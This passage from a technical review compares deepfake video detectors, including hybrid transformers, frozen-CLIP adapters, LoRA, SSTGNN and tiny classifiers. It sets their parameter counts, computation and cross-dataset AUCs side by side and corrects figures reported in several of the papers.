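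The full detector, trained on all of FaceForensics++ HQ without pretraining, reached an AUC of 86.9% on Celeb-DF and 74.0% on the DFDC preview set. The transformer's contribution was tested only on FaceForensics++, so its effect on unfamiliar datasets is unknown.

In *Detecting Low-Quality Deepfake Videos Using 3D Residual Vision Transformer*, Saga, Lili and colleagues (2025) keep ordinary 3D filters, reasoning that heavy compression damages detail within frames more than patterns over time. Their detector runs a 3D ResNet-50, pretrained on action recognition, on 16 frames. They remove its last group of layers to preserve fine detail, and also remove an early temporal downsampling step. The ResNet outputs a 14 × 14 grid for each of 16 time steps, which the detector cuts into patches for a transformer with separate attention.

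Removing the last layers reduces computation, but keeping all 16 time steps increases it. With standard filters and the stated output size, the convolutions need about 110 billion multiply-adds, compared with about 6 billion for CAST's backbone on the same number of frames.

The best patch size was 14 × 14, which covers the whole grid and leaves one token per frame. The spatial step then has no other patches to compare, so this "separate" attention works only over time, as in FTCN.

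This choice also means that the stated count of 62.7 million parameters is probably too low. By the paper's formula, converting a 14 × 14 patch with 1,024 channels into a token of 384 numbers takes 77 million parameters, and the stated file size of 361 megabytes would hold about 90 million at four bytes each. Saga and colleagues recommend the detector for servers and offline analysis rather than real-time use.

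They tested the parts on heavily compressed FaceForensics++ videos:

| Version | DeepFakes, accuracy | DeepFakes, AUC | Face2Face, accuracy | Face2Face, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D ResNet-50 | 89.64 | 95.17 | 75.36 | 84.57 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 93.93 | 97.83 | 82.50 | 91.16 |
| 3D ResNet-50, joint attention | 92.50 | 97.80 | 84.29 | 92.81 |
| 3D ResNet-50, separate attention | 94.29 | 98.43 | 91.07 | 94.94 |

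The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 280 videos for each forging method. On a test set of that size, adding the transformer with separate attention let the model classify one more DeepFakes video and 24 more Face2Face videos correctly. Switching from 2D to 3D convolutions changed the AUC more than adding the transformer did on both methods.

The advantage of separate over joint attention is harder to explain, because the two make almost the same comparisons when each frame is a single token. If the joint version used smaller patches, the test changed the patch size as well as the type of attention.

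Saga and colleagues compare their detector mainly with single-frame detectors. On low-quality videos covering all four FaceForensics++ manipulation methods, its accuracy is 90.38%, below the 92.82% that Xu and colleagues report for TALL-Swin. When it is trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on DFDC, its AUC is 71.33%, about five points lower than TALL-Swin's.

*Deepfake Detection Method Based on Spatio-Temporal Information Fusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest example of a hybrid that only adds parameters and computation. It combines the scores of the full two-network I3D with those of a Vision Transformer (ViT). The common base-size ViT has about 86 million parameters, more than three times as many as the two I3D networks together, and the detector must also calculate optical flow.

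This detector, trained and tested on Celeb-DF, has an AUC of 98.16% in one comparison and 98.46% in another. De Lima and colleagues had already reached 97.59% with the colour I3D network alone, though in a different set-up. Wang and colleagues don't test their detector without the transformer, so there is little evidence that the extra computation helps.

### Transformers that separate space and time

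ISTVT, the Interpretable Spatial-Temporal Video Transformer (2023), keeps more information about position. According to *Deepfake Detection* (2023), it combines separate attention with a "self-subtract" mechanism for finding inconsistencies over time. It can also map the regions that most influenced its classification. It needs far more operations than TALL-Swin, so separate attention alone doesn't make a detector lightweight.

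MINTIME (2022) feeds the output of a convolutional backbone into a video transformer and handles videos with several people. It masks comparisons between different people's faces so that a change of person isn't treated as an inconsistency over time.

Nie, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *DIP*, question whether a detector should give equal weight to space and time. Their transformer takes 16 frames and applies three layers of spatial attention followed by one of temporal attention, a pattern it repeats three times. They also tried other ratios, training on FaceForensics++ and testing on Celeb-DF:

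| Spatial layers per unit | Temporal layers per unit | AUC on Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 79.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 83.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 85.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 88.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 87.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 86.4 |

If every version repeated its unit three times, the networks also differed in depth. However, the version with three spatial layers and one temporal layer scores 8.6 points higher than the equally deep version with one spatial layer and three temporal layers. More temporal attention therefore isn't always better, although FTCN did well with almost no spatial filtering.

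DIP then uses cross-attention to compare horizontal and vertical patterns. Nie and colleagues observed that motion in a fake can be uneven in different ways in each direction. The network takes the average or maximum along each row and column of patches, and again over the frames, then compares the row vectors with the column vectors, which requires very few comparisons. Because the frames are merged before this step, any evidence about time must come from the earlier layers.

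Adding cross-attention to the basic transformer raised the AUC from 84.3% to 85.1% on Celeb-DF and from 79.8% to 84.6% on the DFDC preview set. Adding a module that models how motion spreads between neighbouring regions then raised the scores to 87.5% and 85.2%, and a training penalty based on that module raised them to 88.3% and 88.6%.

*Vulnerability-Aware Spatio-Temporal Learning for Generalizable and Interpretable Deepfake Video Detection* (Nguyen, Astrid and colleagues, 2025) introduces FakeSTormer, which is built on the video transformer TimeSformer and has no convolutional backbone. Each of TimeSformer's 12 blocks applies attention separately over space and time. FakeSTormer gives each frame its own spatial token and each patch position its own temporal token, to keep spatial and temporal evidence separate. After a short warm-up, training updates the whole backbone, unlike adapter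 methods, which leave the large network frozen.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the computation for separate spatial and temporal attention as proportional to T² + N², where T is the number of frames and N is the number of patches per frame. This counts the spatial comparisons for one frame and the temporal comparisons for one patch position, but the network makes these comparisons for every frame and every position. For 16 frames of 196 patches, their formula gives 38,672 comparisons instead of 664,832.

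A standard TimeSformer has about 120 million parameters. With 16-pixel patches and 768 channels, it needs roughly 92 billion multiply-adds for four frames and 370 billion for 16. The extra frames hardly help FakeSTormer, whose AUC rises from 92.4% to 92.8% on Celeb-DF and from 74.6% to 75.1% on DFDC. Nguyen and colleagues use four frames in most of their experiments.

These are the cross-dataset AUCs for detectors trained on FaceForensics++:

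| Detector | Stated parameters | Fakes used in training | Celeb-DF | DFDC preview | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST-B0 | – | Ordinary | 77.0 | – | 81.3 |
| FTCN with transformer | 26.6 million | Ordinary | 86.9 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Saga and colleagues | 62.7 million | Ordinary | – | – | 71.3 |
| DIP | – | Ordinary, with alterations | 88.4 | 88.0 | 79.9 |
| FakeSTormer, four frames | – | Synthetic | 92.4 | 90.0 | 74.6 |

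ISTVT scores 84.1% on Celeb-DF. Its other commonly cited score is 74.2%, which Nie and colleagues list under DFDC and Nguyen and colleagues list under the DFDC preview set. Nie and colleagues also swap FTCN's scores on these two sets. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced FTCN, report 74.0% on the preview set. Such mistakes matter because the two sets can differ greatly in difficulty. FakeSTormer, for example, scores 15 points higher on the preview set than on the full one.

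### Whether the gain comes from the network or the training data

FakeSTormer has the best Celeb-DF score in the table, but it trains on different fakes from the other detectors. Nguyen and colleagues use only the real videos in FaceForensics++ and make their own fakes, called self-blended videos, by blending altered copies of a real face using a mask. The person stays the same, but the blending leaves a faint seam like the one around a swapped face.

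The program uses the same blending settings in every frame of a video. When the facial landmarks move too far between frames, it moves them back towards their previous positions. It rounds the size of this correction, which leaves slight irregularities over time. A detector trained on these videos has to learn subtle faults instead of the quirks of four forging programs.

Because the program made the seam, it can also calculate exactly where the seam is. If M is the share of one copy in the blend at a given point, the strength of the seam there is:

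B = 4M(1 − M)

An equal blend (M = 0.5) gives B = 1, a 90% share gives B = 0.36, and a point taken from only one copy gives B = 0. During training, one extra branch predicts how B changes from frame to frame, and another predicts how strong the fault is in each frame. The program also hides some of the strongest parts of the seam so the network can't depend on them alone.

Training on synthetic fakes accounts for most of the improvement in Nguyen and colleagues' own tests. A TimeSformer trained on the original fakes had an average AUC of 61.5% on five unfamiliar datasets. Replacing those fakes with synthetic ones, called self-blended videos, raised it to 83.5%, and the branches and hidden patches together raised it to 85.9%.

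The baseline looks unusually weak, though. It scored 61.5% on Celeb-DF, while Nie and colleagues report 80.5% for ViViT, a similar video transformer trained on FaceForensics++. The 22-point gain may therefore overstate how much synthetic fakes would help a well-trained detector.

A fairer test trains different networks on the same fakes. *Vulnerability-Aware Spatio-Temporal Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Video Detection*, the supplement to the conference version of the work, compares a 3D ResNet with TimeSformer, both without pretraining. Its published averages include FaceForensics++, the source of the training videos. Leaving that dataset out gives these average AUCs on the five unfamiliar ones:

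| Fakes used in training | 3D ResNet | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| FaceSwap | 55.6 | 47.7 |
| Face2Face | 57.5 | 58.3 |
| NeuralTextures | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| Self-blended videos | 77.5 | 83.4 |

When both networks are trained on self-blended videos, TimeSformer beats the 3D ResNet by 5.9 points. With ordinary fakes, its lead is at most 3.7 points, and it does much worse after training on FaceSwap. The training data makes a larger difference. Switching from NeuralTextures, the best of the ordinary fakes, to self-blended videos adds 11.4 points for the 3D ResNet and 13.6 for TimeSformer. The architecture seems to matter too, but the two networks also differ in size, so attention may not explain all of TimeSformer's lead.

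The synthetic fakes have to be consistent from frame to frame. When Nguyen and colleagues blended each frame independently, the average AUC of their basic detector was 50.2%, no better than guessing. Keeping the blending settings constant across frames raised it to 78.9%, and smoothing the landmarks raised it to 83.5%. Independent blending makes the seam jump between frames, and a network that learns to spot this obvious fault may never learn the subtler ones in real deepfakes.

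Training on better fakes adds no computation when the detector runs, so it could also benefit smaller hybrids. Training FTCN or CAST on self-blended videos would make it clearer how much accuracy a full video transformer adds.

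## Training a small part of a large pretrained model

FakeSTormer retrains its whole backbone. Other detectors start from a much larger pretrained network, freeze it and train only a small addition. Most use CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each produce a list of numbers, and the two lists are similar when the text fits the picture. The large version of the image encoder, a 24-layer transformer, has about 303 million parameters.

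Freezing most of a pretrained network's weights preserves what it learned in pretraining. FaceForensics++ has only 1,000 real videos, and a network with 303 million trainable parameters can easily memorise their quirks. Freezing also saves memory during training, but it doesn't make the finished detector smaller, so a detector listed at 3 million trainable parameters can be far larger than one with 27 million parameters in total.

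### Adapters and low-rank updates

A transformer layer consists mostly of matrices that turn one list of numbers into another. An adapter is a small trainable module placed after one of these matrices. It reduces a list of n numbers to m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to n numbers and adds it to the original list. The adapter has about 2nm weights.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead trains a correction to the frozen matrix W. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices, A and B. A reduces the input x to r numbers, and B expands them to the size of the output.

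output = Wx + BAx

As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, the correction has r × (inputs + outputs) weights, while the full matrix has inputs × outputs. For a matrix with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, a common size in CLIP's large image encoder, the numbers are:

| Method | Weights trained | Weights in the finished layer |
|---|---|---|
| Training the whole matrix | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
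| LoRA with r = 8 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
| Adapter with m = 64 | 131,072 | 1,179,648 |

After training, the program can add BA to W once and discard the two narrow matrices. This is why *LoRA* (2021) reports no extra latency. An adapter can't be merged this way because it includes a nonlinear step, so it adds computation every time the detector runs.

The memory saving comes mainly from the optimizer, the part of the training program that updates the weights. Adam, the usual optimizer, needs a gradient and two running averages for every trainable weight. At four bytes per number, training all of CLIP's image encoder takes 3.6 gigabytes for these values alone. Frozen weights need none of them, but the error signal must still pass back through the frozen layers to reach trainable parts near the input, so the program has to keep many of the feature maps in memory. For the language model GPT-3,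 *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters but only a threefold reduction in memory.

### The spatio-temporal adapter

CLIP encodes one image at a time. *Generalizing Deepfake Video Detection with Plug-and-Play* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) freezes CLIP's image encoder and inserts adapters that let it compare the frames of an eight-frame clip.

Each adapter reduces the number of channels, then sends the features down two paths. One applies spatial filters to each frame, and the other applies temporal filters, which combine values at the same position across three, five or seven frames. Cross-attention then compares the two outputs in both directions. The adapter averages the two results and expands the average to the original number of channels for the frozen network.

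The depthwise filters have only 83 spatial and 15 temporal weights per channel, so nearly all of the 46 million trainable parameters must be in the projections and cross-attention. Cross-attention also takes a lot of computation. A clip of eight 224 × 224 frames has 2,048 patches, and cross-attention in both directions makes about 8.4 million comparisons between them. A frozen CLIP layer makes only about 0.5 million because it handles each frame separately. The adapter's fewer channels offset some of this difference, but the detector is "lightweight" only in how much of it is trained.

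Yan and colleagues also make their own training fakes. They noticed that in face swaps, the eyes, nose and mouth drift slightly between frames even when the head is nearly still. Their method, video-level blending, adds this drift to real videos:

1. Make a copy of a frame and apply a small random rotation, change of size and shift.
2. Draw a soft mask around each facial feature. The mask is 1 at the feature's landmarks and falls steadily to 0 at a set distance.
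3. For each feature, blend the copy into the original according to the mask.
4. Take a weighted average of the blended pictures, then repeat the process on the next frame with new random values.

If the mask reaches 0 at 20 pixels from a landmark, its value at 5 pixels is 0.75. With four equally weighted features whose masks don't overlap, the altered copy contributes only 19% of the final value at that point. Each frame looks almost untouched, so the network has to learn from the changes between frames.

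This seems to conflict with the results of Nguyen and colleagues, whose detector did no better than guessing when they blended each frame independently. The soft masks may explain the difference, because they leave no sharp seam that could shift position between frames.

After training on FaceForensics++, the versions had these AUCs:

| Version | Celeb-DF | WildDeepfake |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 90.0 | 79.4 |
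| With the adapter | 92.6 | 84.2 |
| With the adapter and video-level blending | 94.7 | 84.8 |

The network in the first row appears to have had all its weights trained, since Yan and colleagues list it at 307 million parameters in a column that otherwise counts only trained parameters. The adapter's gain may therefore come partly from freezing CLIP rather than from comparing frames. The size of the frozen network matters more than either addition. With the smaller, 84-million-parameter CLIP encoder, the complete method reached only 86.6% on Celeb-DF.

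### Three ways to adapt CLIP to single frames

RepDFD, the detector in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, leaves every weight in CLIP unchanged. It shrinks each frame to 156 × 156 pixels and surrounds it with a 34-pixel border of learned colour values. These 3 × (224² − 156²) = 77,520 values are the detector's only trainable parameters. CLIP then compares the bordered picture with two sentences, one describing a real photo and one a fake. In the sentence describing a fake, numbers from a separate face-recognition network replace a word.

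*Forensics Adapter* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2024) runs a small eight-layer transformer alongside CLIP's image encoder. The transformer learns to find the seam where a forged face meets the original picture. Its early layers receive CLIP's features, and it directs copies of CLIP's classification token towards suspicious patches. The added parts have 5.7 million parameters.

*Unleashing Vision-Language Semantics for Deepfake Video Detection* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents VLAForge, which also adds a small transformer, and uses CLIP's text encoder too. It inserts CLIP's summary of the face into two sentences, one about a real person and one about a fake person, then compares every patch of the face with both. The full detector trains only 3.28 million parameters, less than 1% of the network, but scored 96.8% on Celeb-DF, compared with 60.3% for frozen CLIP with simple sentences.

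All three detectors score single frames and average the results, despite the word "video" in the title of the VLAForge paper.

### Small to train, large to run

Zhu and colleagues compare six detectors in a table of model complexity. These are its parameter counts, times and AUCs:

| Detector | Listed parameters | Training (ms) | Inference (ms) | Celeb-DF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCL | 19.35 million | – | – | 82.3 | 76.7 |
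| FTCN | 26.6 million | – | – | 86.9 | 74.0 |
| CFM | 25.37 million | – | – | 89.7 | 80.2 |
| RepDFD | 0.078 million | 1,832.4 | 42.3 | 89.9 | 81.0 |
| Forensics Adapter | 5.7 million | 933.3 | 21.2 | 95.7 | 87.2 |
| VLAForge | 3.28 million | 1,410.0 | 41.7 | 96.8 | 89.6 |

The parameter column mixes two kinds of count. DCL and CFM are frame-based detectors that retrain their whole backbones, as *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* points out, and FTCN trains its entire network from scratch. Their counts therefore cover everything they store. The other three counts leave out CLIP. Its text encoder has about 124 million parameters, going by its standard layer sizes, which gives these totals, with the spatio-temporal adapter added for comparison:

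| Detector | Trained (millions) | Stored (millions) | Compares frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCL | 19.35 | 19.35 | No |
| CFM | 25.37 | 25.37 | No |
| FTCN | 26.6 | 26.6 | Yes |
| Forensics Adapter | 5.7 | about 309 | No |
| Spatio-temporal adapter | 46 | about 353 | Yes |
| RepDFD | 0.078 | about 427, plus the face-recognition network | No |
| VLAForge | 3.28 | about 430 | No |

VLAForge's listed parameter count is an eighth of FTCN's, but it stores about 16 times as many parameters, which take up 1.7 gigabytes against FTCN's 106 megabytes at four bytes each. The small listed counts are still useful to a company that already keeps CLIP on its servers for other work, because RepDFD's border would add only 0.3 megabytes of storage. However, CLIP would have to process every frame again because the border changes the picture.

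The trainable parameter counts also don't predict speed. RepDFD has the fewest trainable parameters but the longest average inference time, although its 0.6-millisecond gap to VLAForge is within the variation between measurements. Forensics Adapter takes half as long as RepDFD despite having 73 times as many trainable parameters. The text encoder probably explains much of the difference. Forensics Adapter doesn't use it, whereas RepDFD and VLAForge have to run it again for every frame because they insert information about each face into their sentences.

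RepDFD is also the slowest to train. Its border is part of the input image, so gradients have to pass back through all of CLIP's image encoder to reach it.

Two of the DFDC accuracies in the table also need correction. FTCN's 74.0% is its score on the DFDC preview set. CFM's 80.2% also matches the preview score reported by Yan and colleagues, who give 70.6% for the full dataset. The CLIP-based detectors are therefore further ahead on DFDC than the table shows.

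### Does training fewer parameters improve accuracy?

*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* argues that training very few parameters preserves CLIP's ability to generalise. It compares several ways of adapting the large CLIP model, giving the average AUC on Celeb-DF, WildDeepfake and the DFDC preview set:

| What is trained | Trained parameters | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image encoder | 303 million | 81.3 |
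| LoRA and adapters (MoE-FFD) | 41.34 million | 81.2 |
| A border around the picture (RepDFD) | 0.078 million | 91.0 |
| The wording of the text prompt | 0.057 million | 74.9 |
| One final layer | 0.002 million | 75.6 |

The two methods that train the fewest parameters are the least accurate, probably because they change how the detector uses CLIP's image features but not the features themselves. Accuracy therefore doesn't rise steadily as the number of trained parameters falls.

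RepDFD's lead is also hard to reproduce. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-ran it in *Spatiotemporal Message Flow Adapter for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* and measured 83.8% on Celeb-DF instead of 89.9%, and 82.6% on the DFDC preview set instead of 95.0%. Their figures would lower its average in the table to 83.9%, not far above the average for training the whole encoder. That baseline is also uncertain, because full training of CLIP's large encoder gave 83.1% on Celeb-DF in this comparison but 90.0% in the experiments of Yan and colleagues. Forensics Adapter and VLAForge lost only about one to two points on Celeb-DF when Shang and colleagues re-ran them.

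### What comparing frames adds

Shang and colleagues also built their own detector, STFlow, which uses spatial and temporal adapters on the same frozen CLIP encoder, so their effects can be measured separately. The spatial adapter examines each frame for signs of forgery, and masks of the facial features and altered areas guide its training. The temporal adapter reduces each token to 256 numbers, compares the tokens at the same position across eight frames, and adds a small correction to CLIP's features.

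| Adapters | Celeb-DF | DFDC | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.5 | 74.2 | 77.0 |
| Temporal only | 83.3 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| Spatial only | 91.2 | 78.1 | 86.5 |
| Both | 95.3 | 85.0 | 92.0 |

The temporal adapter adds 5.5 points on average to a detector that already has the spatial one. This is better evidence that comparing frames helps than the spatio-temporal adapter's test, because CLIP stays frozen in every row. STFlow uses only every tenth frame, so the gain can't come from flicker between consecutive frames. It may come from slower changes, such as a gradual drift in the person's apparent identity.

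In the same study, CLIP with plain LoRA adapters reached 86.9% on Celeb-DF, about ten points above CLIP without adapters but well below STFlow, whose adapters also had guidance from masks.

Even so, the best single-frame detectors are about as accurate as STFlow. STFlow's main version averages 92.8% over the five datasets, and VLAForge averages 92.0% in the re-runs. Changing STFlow's batch size from eight to 16 clips changed its average by 0.8 points, the same as the gap between the two detectors. On DFDC, VLAForge is ahead by about three points.

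A detector with a frozen backbone can still fail on new kinds of fakes. DFD-FCG is also built on frozen CLIP and compares frames, but it fell to 49.8% on the recent generated videos in DF26.

### Why a larger encoder trained faster

In *Preserving Forgery Artifacts*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied fully generated video rather than face swaps. They replaced CLIP with the image encoder from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes pictures, video and text. This encoder has 668.7 million parameters and accepts frames of different sizes and shapes, so fine detail isn't lost by shrinking them. It models time by cutting the video into patches that each cover the same spot in two frames.

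The table below gives memory use for batches of four videos, training time on A100 graphics processors, and accuracy on Magic Videos, a test set from six recent generators.

| Encoder and frame size | Trained (millions) | Stored (millions) | Memory (GB) | Hours per epoch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 224 × 224 | 303.2 | 303.2 | 21.5 | 9.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen, 224 × 224 | 668.7 | 668.7 | 16.0 | 2.3 | 73.7 |
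| Qwen, up to 448 × 448 | 668.7 | 668.7 | 37.9 | 7.0 | 81.2 |
| Qwen with LoRA, up to 448 × 448 | 2.6 | 671.3 | 27.4 | 5.5 | 78.7 |

At the same frame size, the Qwen encoder trained 4.1 times faster than CLIP despite having more than twice as many parameters. Li and colleagues list slightly more operations for Qwen (656 billion) than for CLIP (623 billion). The totals are close because Qwen pairs frames, which halves the number of patches and roughly offsets the extra parameters.

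Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's training speed to bfloat16 and Flash Attention. Bfloat16 uses 16 bits per number instead of 32, so the processor moves less data and can use faster circuits. Flash Attention calculates attention in small blocks, which avoids storing the full table of comparisons. Neither is specific to Qwen, so CLIP would probably train much faster with them too. The result shows that parameter count is a poor guide to training time, but not that the larger network is inherently faster.

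The version of Qwen that trained fastest was less accurate than CLIP. Qwen was more accurate only with larger frames, which brought its training time to seven hours, about a quarter less than CLIP's. These training times don't show how quickly either detector would check a video.

LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by more than 99%, but it cut memory use by only 28% and training time by 21%. The gradients and the optimizer's running averages for 668.7 million weights take about 8 gigabytes at 32 bits, which accounts for most of the 10.5 gigabytes saved. Training with LoRA still requires keeping the frozen weights and the feature maps in memory.

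LoRA was also 2.5 points less accurate than training the whole encoder, whereas the adapter papers found the opposite with CLIP on face swaps. The training data may explain the difference. Li and colleagues used 140,000 videos, half of them from 15 generators, which makes a large network much less likely to memorise the quirks of a few forging programs.

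## Very small networks and compression after training

CLIP's image encoder takes up 1.2 gigabytes even if a team trains only a few of its weights. A phone detector must be small when it runs, so some researchers design tiny networks and others shrink a large one after training. Both approaches can cut storage to a tenth or less. Running time and memory use usually fall much less, and some published parameter counts leave out the steps that take the most computation.

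### SSTGNN: turning a video into a graph

*When Deepfake Detection Meets Graph Neural Network*, by Liu and colleagues, presents SSTGNN, which represents a video as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes are patches of the video's frames. Each layer of a graph neural network updates every node with information from the nodes linked to it. The layer uses the same weights at every node, so adding patches doesn't add weights.

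The program builds the graph in three steps:

1. It cuts each frame into patches of 32 × 32 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers with the first part of a ResNet-50.
2. It compares the patches within each frame and links those whose lists are similar enough.
3. It compares each patch with the one at the same position in the next frame. If their contents and their links to other patches are similar enough, it links them too.

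SSTGNN then analyses the graph in two ways. One is a learned spectral filter, which separates features that change gradually across linked patches from those that change sharply:

filtered X = U φ(λ) Uᵀ X

X holds the patches' features. Each column of U is a pattern across the patches, and its λ measures how sharply that pattern changes between linked patches. A small network learns φ, which sets how much of each pattern to keep. If two linked patches have the values 6 and 2, a filter that keeps only the smooth part outputs their average, 4, for both patches, and one that keeps only the sharp part outputs their differences from that average, 2 and −2.

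The other analysis uses negative edges, which have a weight of −1 and are meant to carry differences. Within each block of 2 × 2 patches, they link the top-left patch to the other three. If the top-left value is 5 and the others are 5, 5 and 9, subtracting 5 from each gives 0, 0 and 4, so the odd patch stands out. Negative edges also link each patch to the same position in the next frame. One attention layer processes the ordinary edges and another processes the negative ones. The classifier combines their outputs with the filtered features.

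In the published formulas, though, the negative edges don't subtract anything. The edges only determine which patches exchange information, and the attention layers then calculate new weights that are always positive. Liu and colleagues prove that their spatial edges can reproduce subtraction, but the proof assumes a simpler layer without attention. The detector can still learn differences between frames, because another step joins each patch's features to those from the next frame and passes them through a small trainable network.

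### What SSTGNN saves

Liu and colleagues measured these costs on the DeepFakes part of FaceForensics++:

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Training (seconds) | Inference (ms) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALL | 86.91 | 7,210 | 14 | 28.4 |
| DCL | 38.69 | 6,236 | 12 | 24.3 |
| MINTIME | 33.64 | 14,760 | 23 | 23.0 |
| STIL | 22.69 | 5,986 | 12 | 18.8 |
| SSTGNN | 2.05 | 4,698 | 10 | 8.5 |

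TALL has 42 times as many parameters as SSTGNN but takes only 1.4 times as long to run. The gap is smaller on Face2Face videos, where TALL takes 14 milliseconds and SSTGNN takes 11.

Much of this comes from SSTGNN's shortened ResNet-50, which keeps only the early layers. At the standard layer sizes, those layers have about 1.44 million parameters, 6% of the full network's, but account for about 44% of its arithmetic because their feature maps are large.

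The weights take up only about 8 megabytes of the 8.5 gigabytes of memory. The larger figure is probably the memory used in training, with batches of 16, so it doesn't show how much a phone would need. It must also be a total across several graphics cards, since TALL's 28.4 gigabytes wouldn't fit on one of the 24-gigabyte cards that Liu and colleagues used.

The second version of the paper reports a memory saving of 119.6%, which is impossible. STIL, the runner-up, uses 119.6% more memory than SSTGNN, so SSTGNN saves 54% compared with STIL and 70% compared with TALL. Because of the same mistake, the paper reports a 21.5% saving in training time as 27.4%.

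### How accurate SSTGNN is

Several averages in that version also don't match the scores beside them. For detectors trained and tested on the same dataset, it gives SSTGNN an average AUC of 99.51% over seven datasets, but the seven scores average 98.94%. STIL's scores average 98.66%. The two detectors have about the same average on six of the datasets, so SSTGNN's lead comes from the seventh, WildDeepfake, where it scores 94.36% and STIL scores 92.36%.

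A harder test trains each detector on one FaceForensics++ method and tests it on the other three. These are the averages, recalculated from the individual scores:

| Trained on | SSTGNN | STIL | DCL | RECCE | MultiAtt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 73.8 | 60.5 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| Face2Face | 74.0 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| FaceSwap | 64.1 | 45.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 70.6 |
| NeuralTextures | 84.3 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

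SSTGNN comes first in three of the four rows. After training on FaceSwap it comes fourth, although the printed average of 72.56% puts it third. All these fakes are based on the same 1,000 real videos. Liu and colleagues also describe training on the whole of FaceForensics++ and testing on WildDeepfake, Celeb-DF and DFDC, but the second version of the paper gives no results.

The SSTGNN paper evaluates detectors on fully generated video, training them on the output of three generators and testing on three others. SSTGNN's AUC averaged 97.7%, ahead of STIL at 95.4% and TALL at 94.6%. DCL, which scores single frames, reached 97.2%.

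Comparing frames also contributes little within SSTGNN. On NeuralTextures, removing the temporal parts lowered accuracy from 95.63% to 95.08%, while removing the spectral filter lowered it to 93.78% and removing the spatial part lowered it to 92.90%. Larger patches of 56 × 56 pixels gave a slightly higher AUC than the standard size (99.03% against 98.76%). They would cut a 224 × 224 frame from 49 nodes to 16, so the graph could probably be smaller without harming detection.

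### A MobileNet with a recurrent layer

*LightFakeDetect* (2025) presents a more conventional small detector. It takes 40 to 55 face crops from each video and runs each through MobileNet v1, an image network for phones built from depthwise-separable layers. An attention module then strengthens the most informative channels and positions in each resulting 7 × 7 feature map.

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) processes the maps in order and keeps a running summary of the video in 128 numbers. At each frame, a learned gate sets how far each number moves towards a new value. For example, if the old value is 0.8, the new one is 0.2 and the gate is 0.25, the number becomes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

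The detector has 22.8 million parameters, about as many as STIL, but MobileNet accounts for only 3.2 million. The design flattens each 7 × 7 map with 1,024 channels into a list of 50,176 numbers, and the first GRU layer has three sets of weights connecting that list to its 128 outputs:

3 × 128 × (50,176 + 128) = 19.3 million

Averaging each channel over the feature map, as CAST does, would shrink the whole detector to about 4 million parameters but discard the position of each feature. The published total also appears to leave out the attention module, because MobileNet, the GRU and the final layer add up to exactly that total without it. At the chosen setting, the attention module would add about 2 million parameters.

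The GRU holds about 86% of the listed parameters but does only about 3% of the arithmetic. *LightFakeDetect* reports 63.2 billion operations, which is consistent with processing a whole 55-frame video at about 1.15 billion operations per frame. The listed inference times of 0.8 to 7 seconds per frame on an A100 are far longer than this arithmetic should take, so they probably include other processing.

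The detector's accuracy is 98.2% on Celeb-DF and 95.0% on DFDC, but a program that called every video fake would score 86% and 88%, because fakes make up that share of the test videos. Balanced accuracy, which gives real and fake videos equal weight, is 95.4% on Celeb-DF and 82.9% on DFDC. The two DFDC accuracy figures together imply that the detector wrongly flags about a third of the real videos. Giving real videos extra weight during training raised balanced accuracy on DFDC from 60.1% to 82.9%.

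These results also come from training and testing on the same dataset. TinyDF, a single-frame detector with 5.38 million parameters, reached an AUC of 74.9% on DFDC without training on it, so its result isn't comparable to these.

On Celeb-DF, removing the GRU lowered AUC from 99.8% to 96.3%, so reading the frames in order seems to help. Removing the attention module slightly improved the detector, which made about 12 errors on 1,306 videos instead of 21. Replacing MobileNet with a small ordinary convolutional network produced a detector that labelled every video fake. Its accuracy was still 86.4%, but its AUC was 47.8%.

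### A tiny classifier behind a long pipeline

Rana and Sung (2026), in *DYMAPIA*, describe a classifier with fewer than 14,000 parameters, which would take up about 56 kilobytes. It receives only the parts of each face that earlier steps have marked as suspicious:

1. Mask R-CNN, a network that finds objects and traces their outlines, separates the face from the background.
2. A Fourier transform, which breaks a picture down into coarse and fine patterns, finds unusual fine detail.
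3. A texture measure compares each pixel with its neighbours to find odd skin patterns.
4. An edge detector looks for unnatural outlines, for example around the jaw.
5. Optical flow reveals implausible motion between frames.
6. The program keeps every pixel marked in steps 2 to 5, tidies the combined mask and blacks out the rest of the face.

Most of the computation happens before the classifier runs. A standard Mask R-CNN has about 44 million parameters and needs roughly 130 billion multiply-adds for a full-size picture. The classifier's layer sizes imply that it needs less than half a billion. Optical flow may have no learned parameters, but it still requires estimating motion at 65,536 positions in a 256 × 256 frame. Rana and Sung acknowledge that Mask R-CNN may be too slow for large-scale use. They report that combining the mask steps cuts latency by 22%, but give no times in milliseconds.

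The classifier is also larger than stated. Its layers have about 308,000 weights in total, which is 22 times the published count. One of the final layers accounts for 262,144 of them because it connects 256 inputs to 1,024 outputs. The classifier is still tiny, at about 1.2 megabytes.

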